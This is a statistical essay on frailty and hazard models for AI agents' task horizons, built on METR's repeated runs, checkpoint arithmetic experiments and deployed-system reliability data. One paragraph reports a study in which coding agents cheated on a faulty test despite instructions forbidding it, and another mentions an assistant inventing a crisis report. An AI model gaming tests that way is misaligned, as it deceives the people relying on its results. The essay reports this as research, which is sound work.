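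METR normally estimates a separate β for each model, but Barry found that a single β shared by all models predicts held-out results better. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this, finding the shared β more accurate on 11 of 12 measures. Ord had noticed something similar in the Weibull fits, where the shape changed little as models improved and the progress came from a lower hazard at every task length.

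We would expect a shared β if the slope mainly reflects differences between tasks, since all the models attempt the same ones. But a shared β is weak evidence for this, because the models might also share a pattern of failing within tasks. And when data are noisy, a shared value can predict better than separate ones because it is estimated from more data, even if the true values differ.

Nguyen and Fithian then dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time and let the data determine the relationship, again with one curve for all models. This improved the predictions further. Difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost linearly outside that range. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

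If the curve showed a hazard, agents would almost stop failing between the second and the thirtieth minute of human work and then start failing again. It seems more likely that human time is a poor guide to difficulty in that range. Kwa and colleagues also noticed a jump in their data between tasks of less than a minute, which all come from one set of single-step exercises, and longer tasks, which come from other collections. If the kind of task changes with length, the mix of easy and hard tasks probably changes too, but the frailty calculations assume that the mix stays the same.

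Failures unrelated to task length can also make the failure rate appear to fall. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of failing any task, however short, because it misreads the instructions or the task is broken. Otherwise it fails at a constant rate. If its 50% horizon is two hours, its 80% horizon is 32 minutes, and a Weibull curve through those two points has a shape of 0.86. With a 10% chance of such a failure, the shape is 0.71. Both values lie within the range that Hamilton found for leading models, yet the hazard is constant after the first instant and all tasks are equally risky per minute.

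The fitting method amplifies the effect of failures on easy tasks. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted success rate of 50%. The best-fitting curve is therefore shallower, because a shallower curve gives failures on easy tasks a higher probability.

Errors in the human times assigned to tasks act like frailty. If a task labelled as one hour would really take an expert two, its hazard per labelled hour is twice what it should be. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's task lengths were set by an expert because usable human times were missing. Even if agents had the same constant hazard per true minute on every task, random errors in the labels would tend to make the hazard appear to fall.

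### Would a gamma-Gompertz curve fit?

None of these analyses fits a gamma-Gompertz model to horizon data. Zhao discusses frailty fits from an anonymous 2026 submission, but these combine a Weibull hazard with gamma, lognormal or unrestricted frailty. In a gamma-Gompertz model, the hazard within each task would instead rise exponentially with human time.

Such a model can also produce a falling curve, because the population hazard falls towards its plateau of b/σ² if the initial hazard a is higher. With a = 1 per human hour, b = 0.3 and σ² = 3, the hazard within each task grows by 35% per hour, but the population hazard drops from 1 to a plateau of 0.1. The table compares this model with a METR curve that has the same 50% horizon, 1.77 hours, and a β of 0.8.

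| Human time | METR's curve | Gamma-Gompertz | Gamma-Gompertz population hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97.7% | 98.4% | 0.96 |
| 15 minutes | 82.7% | 82.5% | 0.61 |
| 1 hour | 61.2% | 60.6% | 0.30 |
| 4 hours | 34.2% | 34.6% | 0.14 |
| 16 hours | 14.7% | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| 64 hours | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.10 |

The two curves' success rates differ by less than one percentage point for tasks of up to four hours, and METR has too few tasks to tell them apart in that range. The curves separate on long tasks because the hazard on METR's curve keeps falling towards zero, while the gamma-Gompertz hazard stays at its plateau. For 50 unrelated tasks of 64 hours each, METR's curve predicts two or three successes, while under the gamma-Gompertz model there would almost certainly be none.

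Those tasks are 36 times as long as the agent's 50% horizon. If that horizon is one work week, they would take a person about eight months. Testing an older, weaker agent would be much cheaper, because tasks 36 times its horizon would still be short enough for people to complete and time.

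## What do repeated runs and checkpoints add?

METR runs each agent several times on the same task, but a horizon curve uses only the share of runs that succeed, not how often the runs on a task agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If success depended only on a task's length and on chance, the figure would be about 60%. They use this agreement to give less weight to tasks with many runs, because such runs partly repeat each other. Zhao uses the agreement between runs to estimate how the hazard changes within a task.

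### Why the curve sets only a lower limit

In Zhao's model, every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape k, but tasks differ in frailty. A task that takes a person time t has a cumulative hazard of Z·(t/s)^k, where Z is the task's frailty and s is a scale common to all tasks. The agent completes the task with probability exp(−Z·(t/s)^k). Within a task, the hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. METR's curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), is an average of such probabilities, and any k greater than or equal to β can produce it. The Weibull fits that persuaded Ord therefore don't determine whether the hazard within a task falls, stays constant or rises.

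As task length t shrinks, the failure probability on METR's curve shrinks in proportion to t^β, while that of a single task shrinks in proportion to t^k. METR's curve is an average over tasks, and an average can't shrink faster than everything it averages, so k can't be smaller than β. But k can be larger than β if a few tasks are so frail that the agent still fails them when they are very short.

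### Two runs of the same task

Suppose an agent attempts a task twice, and the two runs have nothing in common except the task. The chance that both succeed is

exp(−Z·(t/s)^k)² = exp(−2Z·(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z·(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k).

The last expression is the chance of completing, in a single run, a task of the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This is true for every frailty, so it is also true on average, provided that the mix of frailties is the same at every length. If S(t) is the single-run success rate, then

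chance that both runs succeed = S(2^(1/k)·t).

The factor 2^(1/k) is 2 for k = 1 and 1.41 for k = 2. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would therefore have a 50% chance of succeeding twice in a row on a one-hour task if k = 1, or on an 85-minute task if k = 2. The table applies the formula to a METR curve with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.8.

| Human time | One run succeeds | Both succeed, k = 0.8 | Both succeed, k = 1 | Both succeed, k = 2 |
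|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 75% | 60% | 64% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 33% | 36% | 43% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 14% | 16% | 20% |

The runs agree more often when k is large. All three cases have the same horizon curve, so if the hazard within tasks rises steeply, the overall curve can be this shallow only if tasks differ greatly from one another. Most tasks are then either very easy or nearly impossible for the agent, and a second run usually ends like the first.

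Repeated runs can also distinguish between gamma frailty variances that the horizon curve could not. If frailty has variance σ², the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is (1 + 2σ²H)^(−1/σ²). At the task length where the agent succeeds half the time, this chance is 25% if σ² is 0, 33% if it is 1, 38% if it is 2 and 41% if it is 3.

We can tell whether the hazard rises or falls without assuming a Weibull form. Suppose the agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks as it is to succeed once on a g-hour task. Then, for any hazard shape, the cumulative hazard at g hours is twice that at one hour. A constant hazard gives g = 2. If g is less than 2, the cumulative hazard has doubled in less than double the time, so its average rate must have risen.

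However, the differences are small. Telling 36% from 43% with one pair of runs per task would take roughly 200 tasks of similar length, almost as many as METR has across all lengths. More runs per task help somewhat, but they don't remove the need for more tasks.

### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the formula to METR's two public datasets, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. The two share 155 tasks. For each model, Zhao fitted METR's curve to the single-run results and measured how far the two-run curve lies to the left of it. This distance is 1/k doublings of task length, so a distance of less than one doubling points to a rising hazard.

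Zhao repeated the analysis for more than 600 combinations of model and specification, varying the weights and the subset of tasks. No 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1, so none showed that the hazard declines within tasks. The hazard could still decline, because a wide interval can include both falling and rising hazards.

There is some evidence that the hazard rises for the leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table gives the estimates of k with their 95% intervals.

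| Model | Older dataset | Newer dataset |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.7 (1.3 to 5.1) | – |
| o3 | 2.6 (1.3 to 5.8) | 2.2 (1.1 to 4.7) |
| GPT-5 | 3.3 (1.9 to 8.1) | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 (1.3 to 6.2) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.1 (1.6 to 33) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 1.5 (0.84 to 2.7) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 1.9 (1.04 to 3.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.8 (0.95 to 3.6) |

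These estimates use only pairs of runs from different batches, where a batch is a group of runs that METR launched at about the same time. If a server problem makes all the runs in a batch fail, their shared failure looks like frailty and raises the estimate of k. Comparing runs across batches removes this error, but not errors that affect several batches alike.

In the older dataset, all five leading models have intervals for k entirely above 1. An estimate of 3.3, as for GPT-5, would mean that doubling a task's length multiplies its cumulative hazard by about ten. For o3 and GPT-5, the ordinary horizon curve already suggests that k is above 1, because their β is 1.07 and 1.11 in this dataset and k can't be below β. The repeated runs add more for the other three models.

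Only five of the ten leading models in the newer dataset have enough runs in different batches, and three of those five have intervals above 1. The result also depends on where the human times come from. Nine of the ten leading models had intervals above 1 when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed and timed.

Across all 20 models in the newer dataset, the median k is about 1.5. It is 1.3 for tasks with measured human times and 1.0 for tasks with estimated times, although only 13 models have enough data for the last figure. Both values are lower than the full dataset's, which suggests that pooling the two kinds of task may create part of the effect. Zhao lists pooling as one possible explanation and errors in the human times as another.

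Several other assumptions could fail:

- The runs of a task must be independent once the task is given. Zhao looked for extra agreement within batches and found no clear sign of it. But in simulations, the test detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 only 5–13% of the time.
- The mix of frailties must be the same at every length, also after any selection. If METR's staff had rerun difficult long tasks more often than easy ones, the set of tasks with two or more runs would violate this.
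- METR's formula must describe the single-run curve correctly. Zhao tried a more flexible curve, but the intervals became too wide to be useful.

Zhao also didn't correct for the large number of intervals, some of which would exclude 1 by chance.

Random errors in the human times matter less. If the recorded time is the true time plus noise, the error tends to lower the estimate of k, so it would hide a rising hazard rather than produce a false one.

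Other researchers have drawn similar conclusions from the same data. According to Zhao, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027, uses METR's repeated runs to estimate the distribution of task frailty without assuming a gamma or any other form, and obtains corrected Weibull shapes above 1. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who found that the ordinary 50% horizon is 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. In Zhao's model this ratio equals 4^(1/k), which gives a k of about 1.6. All three analyses rely on METR's tasks, so their agreement is little evidence that other tasks would give the same result.

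### Dropping the tasks that everyone solves

Removing tasks that all models solve or that no model solves is a serious mistake when estimating k, though evaluators may want to do so because these tasks don't help to rank the models.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 one-hour tasks. It always solves 30 of them, never solves another 30 and has an even chance on each of the remaining 40. A single run succeeds 50% of the time, and two runs both succeed 40% of the time. If other models also always solve the first 30 and never solve the next 30, the filter removes all 60. A single run still succeeds 50% of the time, but two runs both succeed only 25% of the time, the same rate as if all tasks were equally hard, so the filter has removed the evidence of frailty.

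The filter also makes the mix of frailties depend on task length. Among short tasks it mostly removes easy ones, because every model solves them, and among long tasks it mostly removes hard ones. In an example that Zhao calculated, the true value of 1/k is 1, but the filtered data give 1.69, or a k of 0.59, so a constant hazard looks like a steeply falling one. In simulations based on METR's data, the same kind of filter raised 1/k by 0.15 to 0.32.

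### Is a one-hour task the first hour of a longer one?

Even a perfect estimate of k comes from comparing different tasks. Treating k as the shape of the hazard within a single task requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task (the prefix assumption).

Suppose instead that long tasks are harder from the start. One-hour tasks have a constant hazard of 0.2 per hour, two-hour tasks 0.4 and four-hour tasks 0.8. The cumulative hazards at the end of these tasks are 0.2, 0.8 and 3.2, so they grow with the square of the length. If tasks of each length also differ in frailty, repeated runs will correctly give k = 2, even though no task's hazard changes while the agent works on it.

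Zhao proves that success and failure at the end of tasks usually can't reveal a violation of the prefix assumption, which treats every short task as the beginning of a longer one. If the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, one can draw a single survival curve through those chances. The resulting model satisfies the assumption and reproduces the results exactly, however many runs there are. End-of-task results can contradict the assumption only in special cases, for example if agents do better on the longer version of a task. When longer tasks make their own early steps harder, the success rate just falls faster with length, so these results typically can't show the violation.

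The anonymous submission makes the related point that if task difficulty grows as a power of task length, the exponent adds to the estimated shape. In the example above, the shape within tasks is 1, and the growth of difficulty adds another 1.

To test the assumption, an evaluator needs a checkpoint, a point partway through a task where they record whether the run is still correct. They also need tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps.

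### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Zhao ran four such experiments in November 2026. In each instance of the task, the model gets a starting value and two lists of numbers. At every step it multiplies the current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. All values stay between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic is easy, and a program can check each step. The 24-step version of an instance is the first 24 steps of the 48-step version.

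In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, attempted 100 instances eight times at each task length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs (697 of 800) when the task had 24 steps, but in 72% (573 of 800) when the task had 48, even though those first 24 steps were identical.

The pairing allows an exact test. If length made no difference, each instance would be as likely to do better in the long version as in the short one. Of the 100 instances, 65 did worse in the long version, 17 did better and 18 did equally well. Zhao fixed the design and the main analysis before seeing the results, but did not use an external registry.

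The effect appeared again in new sets of 100 instances. The drop was 14.0 percentage points in a replication with the pilot's settings, 12.8 in one with the developers' recommended settings, and 9.5 in another experiment with Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b made so few errors at 24 steps that Zhao used lengths of 48 and 96 instead. On the first 48 steps, the drop was 31.5 points, and the model did worse in the long version on 85 of the 100 instances.

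With the recommended settings, most of the extra errors Qwen3-8B made on the longer task came near the end of the 24 steps that both task lengths shared. Among runs that were correct up to step 18, 1.8% made an error in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The hazard at a given step therefore depended on how much of the task remained.

A 48-step task has longer lists in the prompt than a 24-step task and requires the model to produce more results. To separate the effects of these two changes, Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked only for the first half of the values, which required an extra sentence in the prompt. The table splits the total drop into the contribution of each change, in percentage points. A negative number means the change seemed to help.

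| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for all the steps, without the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for the whole effect, although they added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, they account for about half, and asking for more steps also contributes. Part of this second contribution may come from the 69 of 800 runs at the longest length that gave no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the total drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

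The models may have picked the wrong entry from the longer lists. Of the 100 first errors that Qwen3-8B made in steps 19 to 24 of the long version, 74 are consistent with using a number one or two positions away. Values between 0 and 9 often match by chance, which weakens this evidence. In a larger set of 1,066 errors, 727 matched a nearby position, but 402 also matched a position five or six places away. The longer lists also led the model to write 1.4 times as much text, so the errors could come from the longer reasoning instead.

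### What this does to k

Checkpoints can show whether the hazard rises or falls within a run without the prefix assumption. If an instance's average hazard doesn't rise, its chance of getting through 48 steps is at least the square of its chance of getting through 24. In the pilot's 48-step runs, the chance of finishing was on average 50 percentage points below that square. For gpt-oss-20b, the same comparison between 48 and 96 steps gave a gap of 13 points. So at least some instances had a rising hazard within the long task.

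End-of-task results exaggerated the rise. Zhao applied the anonymous submission's method to the Qwen3-8B data twice, using the recommended settings. Comparing tasks of different lengths gave a k of 7.5, while comparing checkpoints within the 48-step runs gave 4.2. The estimate from task lengths was higher in all five such comparisons. Zhao doesn't estimate how large the gap generally is, because the method often returned its maximum possible value.

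A k above 1 in METR's data could therefore mean that the hazard rises as an agent works, that longer tasks are harder throughout, or both. If agents deteriorate as they work, a developer could split long jobs into shorter ones, although someone would have to verify the intermediate results. In Zhao's experiment, asking for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting value, brought the error rate back to that of a short task. Splitting would help much less if longer tasks are harder throughout.

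The experiments don't show how large the violation is in METR's tasks. They cover two small open models and one kind of arithmetic exercise, without tools or code. A long software task might have a larger codebase and longer instructions, which would act like the longer lists, but nobody has yet measured this by running the same software task at two lengths.

### Would other tasks show the same effect?

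Studies that put several unrelated questions into one prompt have found something similar. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller et al., 2026) used only questions that a model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts. On a set of difficult science questions, every model tested became less accurate when the questions shared a prompt. With ten questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. Li and colleagues measured the starting accuracy in fresh runs, so the drop doesn't come from selecting questions that the model had answered by luck.

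They attribute the loss to an implicit thinking budget. The amount of reasoning a model does on each question falls roughly as the number of questions to the power of −0.54, so with ten questions each gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The loss is largest on questions that need long reasoning. The affected questions are fairly stable for a given model but differ a lot between models, so an evaluator can't test the prefix assumption on one model and apply the result to another.

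Qwen3-8B wrote more text per step when the task was longer (195 tokens instead of 144), so a shrinking budget doesn't explain Zhao's main result. That explanation fits better with a variant in which no step used an earlier result, where the text per step fell from 54 to 48 tokens and accuracy on the shared steps fell by 3.6 points. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) found that the number of items in a prompt affects accuracy more than the length of the text. This agrees with the large effect of Zhao's lists, which added many entries but few tokens.

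Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, scored a long task step by step. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but accuracy at each step still declined as it went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that included a chosen share of errors. The more errors they included, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

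Self-conditioning can't explain a rising hazard in Zhao's experiments, where the first error ends the count, because it affects only runs that already contain an error. After an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is a rising hazard in the strict sense, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. In practical tasks, however, an agent can often make a small mistake and still finish. Self-conditioning could then raise the hazard of failing the whole task, because one small mistake makes the next more likely.

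Evidence from agents that use tools is harder to interpret. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, with three runs per task and partial credit for subtasks. It reports that success falls faster with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks and 22% of long ones, below the predicted 33%.

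That prediction assumes long tasks are about four times as long as short ones. But the long tasks take people 30 to 120 minutes and the short ones five minutes at most, a ratio of at least six. With a ratio of six, the constant-rate prediction is 19%, and the model does slightly better. The comparison therefore can't show whether the hazard rises or falls.

Their subtask scores come closer to a checkpoint. The share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% for short tasks to 25% for tasks of two hours or more. For DeepSeek V3, it rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues see this as a sign that agents persist in their errors, but errors in earlier subtasks can't explain a failure in the first one. The start of a long task may be harder, as in Zhao's experiments. But the first subtasks of long and short tasks involve different work, so comparing them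 doesn't properly test the prefix assumption.

### What a benchmark should record

A proper test needs tasks that start with the same work. A software benchmark could ask an agent to repair a database module and, in a longer version, to repair the same module and then build a new feature on it. In both versions, the benchmark would run the same tests on the repair when the agent declares it finished. Because longer input had a large effect in Zhao's experiments, a third version should contain all the files and instructions of the long task but ask only for the repair.

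The evaluator has to choose the checkpoints before looking at the results, but doesn't have to run every instance at both lengths. When Zhao used one random half of the instances for each length, the difference was still detectable in all 200 random splits of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of another. Running each instance at both lengths can also reveal that some instances get harder and others easier, changes that cancel out in the average.

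Benchmarks should also publish the outcome of each run, not just an average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. This equals 4 × (average of p²) − 4 × (average of p) + 1. The average of p² is the rate at which an agent succeeds on both of two runs of the same task, so it can be calculated from outcome consistency and the average success rate. An agent with an average success rate of 50% and a consistency of 0.4 would succeed on both runs 35% of the time. To estimate k, an evaluator would need these figures separately for each range of task lengths.

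With few runs per task, the published measure is too high. An agent with an even chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0, but with five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average, because the runs split unevenly by chance. Zhao avoids this bias by counting pairs of successful runs. If y of n runs succeed, the estimate of p², the probability that two independent runs of the task both succeed, is y(y − 1)/(n(n − 1)).

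Evaluators should also record the start time of each run, so that analysts can compare runs from different batches, and the source of each human time, given how much the newer METR results depend on it. They should keep tasks that all or no models solve in the dataset. Before they see any results, they should decide how many times to run each task, and they should list any runs that are missing. In a preliminary test by Khanal and colleagues, three models with free access reached their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones. Their apparent success rate was up to 15% too high because the missing tasks were the ones they were most likely to fail.

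## Do deployed AI systems deteriorate, and how much do they differ?

A company may keep an AI assistant in service for years, far longer than the minutes or hours of a benchmark run. Over that time, the gamma-Gompertz model can explain a flattening failure rate only if each deployment's risk rises exponentially with age, some deployments stay riskier than others, and failures remove the riskier ones from service. Records from a personal assistant and from self-driving cars show no sign of an exponential rise, and the systems in them usually stay in use after a failure.

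### How could software age?

Software doesn't wear out, but an AI system can become unreliable when its surroundings change, even if nobody has touched its model. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) list several ways this can happen. Users may start asking different questions, or an outside tool's interface may change. An assistant with a permanent memory may keep reusing facts that are no longer true, a fault they call "zombie memory". In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

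These processes would raise the hazard in different ways. A changed tool would make it jump on a single day. If an assistant saves notes at a steady rate, a fixed share of them are wrong, and each wrong note adds the same risk, the hazard rises linearly. This is the Weibull case with p = 2, where gamma frailty makes the population hazard peak and then fall, with no plateau.

Errors grow exponentially only if existing errors produce new ones. For example, an assistant might base new notes on old ones. If every ten wrong notes led to one more each month, their number would double about every seven months, the same growth rate as in the earlier worked example.

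Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much an agent's history can raise its risk of cheating. Vaid gave coding agents a problem with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Some saw a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the extra risk. The experiment shows that risk can jump after one exposure, but not that it compounds over months.

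Pan and colleagues also cite a survival analysis of long conversations under adversarial pressure, in which abrupt shifts in meaning sharply raised the hazard of an inconsistent answer. But that study measures time in conversation turns, so its hazard is closer to the within-task hazards of AI agents than to the ageing of a deployment.

### One assistant over eight weeks

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one personal AI assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs around the clock. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while all its automatic checks passed. In one, error messages ended up in the assistant's source notes, and the language model turned them into an invented report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

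Within these incidents, Wu counted at least 28 cases in which an error signal never reached a person in usable form. These cases kept appearing at "a roughly constant rate" as safeguards accumulated. Selection can't explain this flat rate, because there was only one system. The repairs mostly worked against the faults they targeted. For 13 of 15 incidents that Wu reviewed, the new checks blocked at least half of later failures of the same class. But new kinds of failure replaced them, and the repairs caused some of these. For example, a helper program meant to fix one silent failure stopped twenty scripts partway through.

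This is weak evidence against ageing. If the hazard had grown by 10% a month, about 13 of the 28 failures would have occurred in the first four weeks and 15 in the last four, a split too even to distinguish from a constant rate. Failures also went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, so the most recent ones are the most likely to be missing, and the true rate could have been rising. Wu and an AI model operated the system together and classified its incidents themselves, without independent checks.

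### Updates turn back the clock

A vendor can return software to roughly its original condition, which isn't possible for people. If an update every six months returns each deployment in the earlier worked example to its day-one condition, the monthly hazard at frailty 1 climbs from 0.010 to 0.018 between updates and drops back at each one, averaging about 0.014. Ageing is still exponential between updates, but it no longer carries over from one update to the next.

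Selection then has no long-term rise to offset, so the population hazard gradually falls towards zero instead of approaching a plateau. After four years, the hazard just after an update is 0.0075, and 566 of the original 1,000 deployments are still running, compared with only 20 without updates. Even imperfect updates limit individual risk. If each one undid half of the accumulated growth (on a logarithmic scale), the hazard at frailty 1 would eventually cycle between 1.8 and 3.3 times its starting level.

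Updates can also introduce faults, so Pan and colleagues treat each update as a repair whose effect engineers have to check by comparing failures before and after it. An analyst therefore needs to know the time since the last update as well as the age of the deployment. Vendors often update old and new installations on the same day. If failures drop that day in installations of every age, the update is a better explanation than age.

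### 482 self-driving cars

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the driver needs to take over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyses four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019, adjusting for each car's mileage. The reports cover 482 cars, 479 disengagements and about 4.3 million miles.

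In September 2026, Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same files by company and month. The table combines the two studies.

| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Frailty variance between cars | Monthly slope (standard error) | Overdispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 0.083 | 0.0001 | −0.021 (0.016) | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 0.120 | 0.0000 | −0.072 (0.012) | 1.09 |
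| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 0.225 | 0.0000 | −0.146 (0.042) | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 0.593 | 0.0197 | +0.008 (0.023) | 1.12 |

The slope is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate per mile. The slopes for Cruise and Pony AI correspond to declines of about 7% and 14% a month. Overdispersion measures how much the monthly counts vary around the trend, and it would be about 1 if disengagements were independent. Hong and colleagues had described Waymo's rate as falling too, but Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's slope from zero after allowing for overdispersion.

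No company's rate clearly rose. Zoox is the least certain case, with a 95% interval that extends to growth of about 5% a month, half the rate in the worked example. However, these slopes measure change over calendar time rather than over a car's age, and engineers were improving the software throughout. A car's sensors might have been deteriorating while its software improved faster.

Disengagement counts also depend on human judgement. A cautious safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody interrupts doesn't count as a disengagement.

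### Do some cars fail more than others?

Hong and colleagues tested for differences between cars by giving each car a gamma-distributed frailty that multiplies its company's rate. The estimated variances are all close to zero, with p-values between 0.84 and 0.997. Böhnstedt's correction for testing a variance of zero would roughly halve the p-values, but there would still be no evidence of frailty.

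With only about one disengagement per car, the test has limited power, but it is stronger for Waymo, whose cars averaged 1.8 each. A rough calculation that assumes all Waymo's cars drove the same distance puts the chance of detecting a frailty variance of 0.5 at well over 90%. The chance is about 70% for a variance of 0.2 and only about a third for 0.1. Waymo's cars could therefore have differed moderately, but probably not as much as the deployments in the worked example. For the other three companies, the chance of detecting even a variance of 0.5 is only about 70% to 75%.

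The result for Pony AI is the hardest to interpret. In the first 200 days, all of its disengagements came from two cars that drove very little. The fitted curve explains them by a company-wide rate that started at about 10 per 1,000 miles and later fell to 0.1, but lasting problems in those two cars could also have contributed.

It makes sense that one company's cars are alike, since they presumably run much the same software. Cars may also have changed drivers and routes often enough for differences in drivers and routes to average out over two years.

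### A different "Gompertz"

Hong and colleagues report that the best of their standard curves for Waymo and Cruise is the "Gompertz" model. This doesn't mean that the cars aged. In software reliability, the name refers to a curve for the cumulative number of failures,

A·g^(q^t) − A·g,

where g and q lie between 0 and 1. (A Gompertz hazard gives a survival curve with a similar formula, but there q is above 1.) As t grows, q^t shrinks to zero, so the cumulative number levels off at A(1 − g) and the failure rate falls to zero. A Gompertz hazard, in contrast, grows without limit.

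The published estimates give Waymo a fitted rate that rises from about 0.08 to 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles in the first eight months and then falls to 0.06 by the end of the second year. However, a logarithmic curve whose rate can never rise fits Waymo's data almost as well.

### Failures that remove nothing

Even if the cars had differed greatly, their differences alone could not have lowered the pooled rate. A car that disengages goes back on the road, so frail cars stay in the fleet, the average frailty remains 1, and the pooled rate equals the baseline rate at every age. Many failures of AI systems are recurrent like this, which is the main obstacle to applying the gamma-Gompertz model to them.

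Selection occurs only if a deployment's chance of removal depends on its risk of failure. Suppose an operator retires a deployment with probability q after each failure, and otherwise restarts it without undoing its ageing. A deployment with frailty Z is then retired at the rate q·Z·h(x), where h is the baseline hazard and H its cumulative value. By the same derivation as before, the remaining deployments have an average frailty of 1/(1 + qσ²H), and their failure rate levels off at b/(qσ²) instead of b/σ².

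The next table uses the worked example again (a = 0.01, b = 0.1, σ² = 0.5) and shows failures per month for each deployment still in use.

| Month | Retire after every failure | Retire after one failure in ten | Never retire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 24 | 0.073 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| 36 | 0.132 | 0.311 | 0.366 |
| 48 | 0.173 | 0.758 | 1.215 |
| 60 | 0.191 | 1.339 | 4.034 |
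| Limit | 0.2 | 2.0 | none |

An operator who retires one failed deployment in ten would still see a steep rise in the failure rate after five years, when only 110 of the original 1,000 deployments remain. The deployments are the same in all three columns, so the height of the plateau depends on the operator's policy as much as on the deployments. Removing deployments for unrelated reasons, such as a contract that ends after two years, doesn't change the average frailty.

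Cars entered and left service in California. Waymo's were active for an average of 12.6 of the 24 months and Cruise's for 6.8. Cruise's rate fell by about three quarters in Hong and colleagues' fitted curve, and selection could have contributed if Cruise had withdrawn its worst cars. But even with a frailty variance of 0.5, retiring exactly the riskier half of the fleet would have cut the rate by only 53%, so better software, easier routes or better new cars must account for some of the decline.

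When systems can fail repeatedly and their risk doesn't affect whether they stay in the sample, the pooled failure rate directly shows the average trend in individual rates, so analysts don't need to estimate frailty first.

### Replaced processors and recalled devices

*Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Min, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of error that could lead to the replacement of a graphics processor in the Titan supercomputer. Failure times depended on the processor's cabinet and its position inside the cabinet.

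If a processor fails because it sits in a hot corner of a cabinet, replacing it leaves the failure rate unchanged, because the new processor sits in the same corner. Likewise, if an assistant fails because an office keeps contradictory files, reinstalling it or even switching to another vendor leaves the frailty in place. Selection begins only when the office stops using AI assistants.

A recall doesn't necessarily take an AI medical device off the market either. In the data Lee and colleagues collected, 60 of 950 products accounted for all 182 recalls. Many of the 60 must have stayed on the market after their first recall, unless several recalls came at once.

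The recall counts suggest that products differ greatly in risk. The 182 recalls affected 60 of the 950 products, but would have affected about 166 if all the products had been equally risky. A gamma frailty model matches this concentration with a variance of about 29, close to the earlier estimate of 23 from the timing of first recalls.

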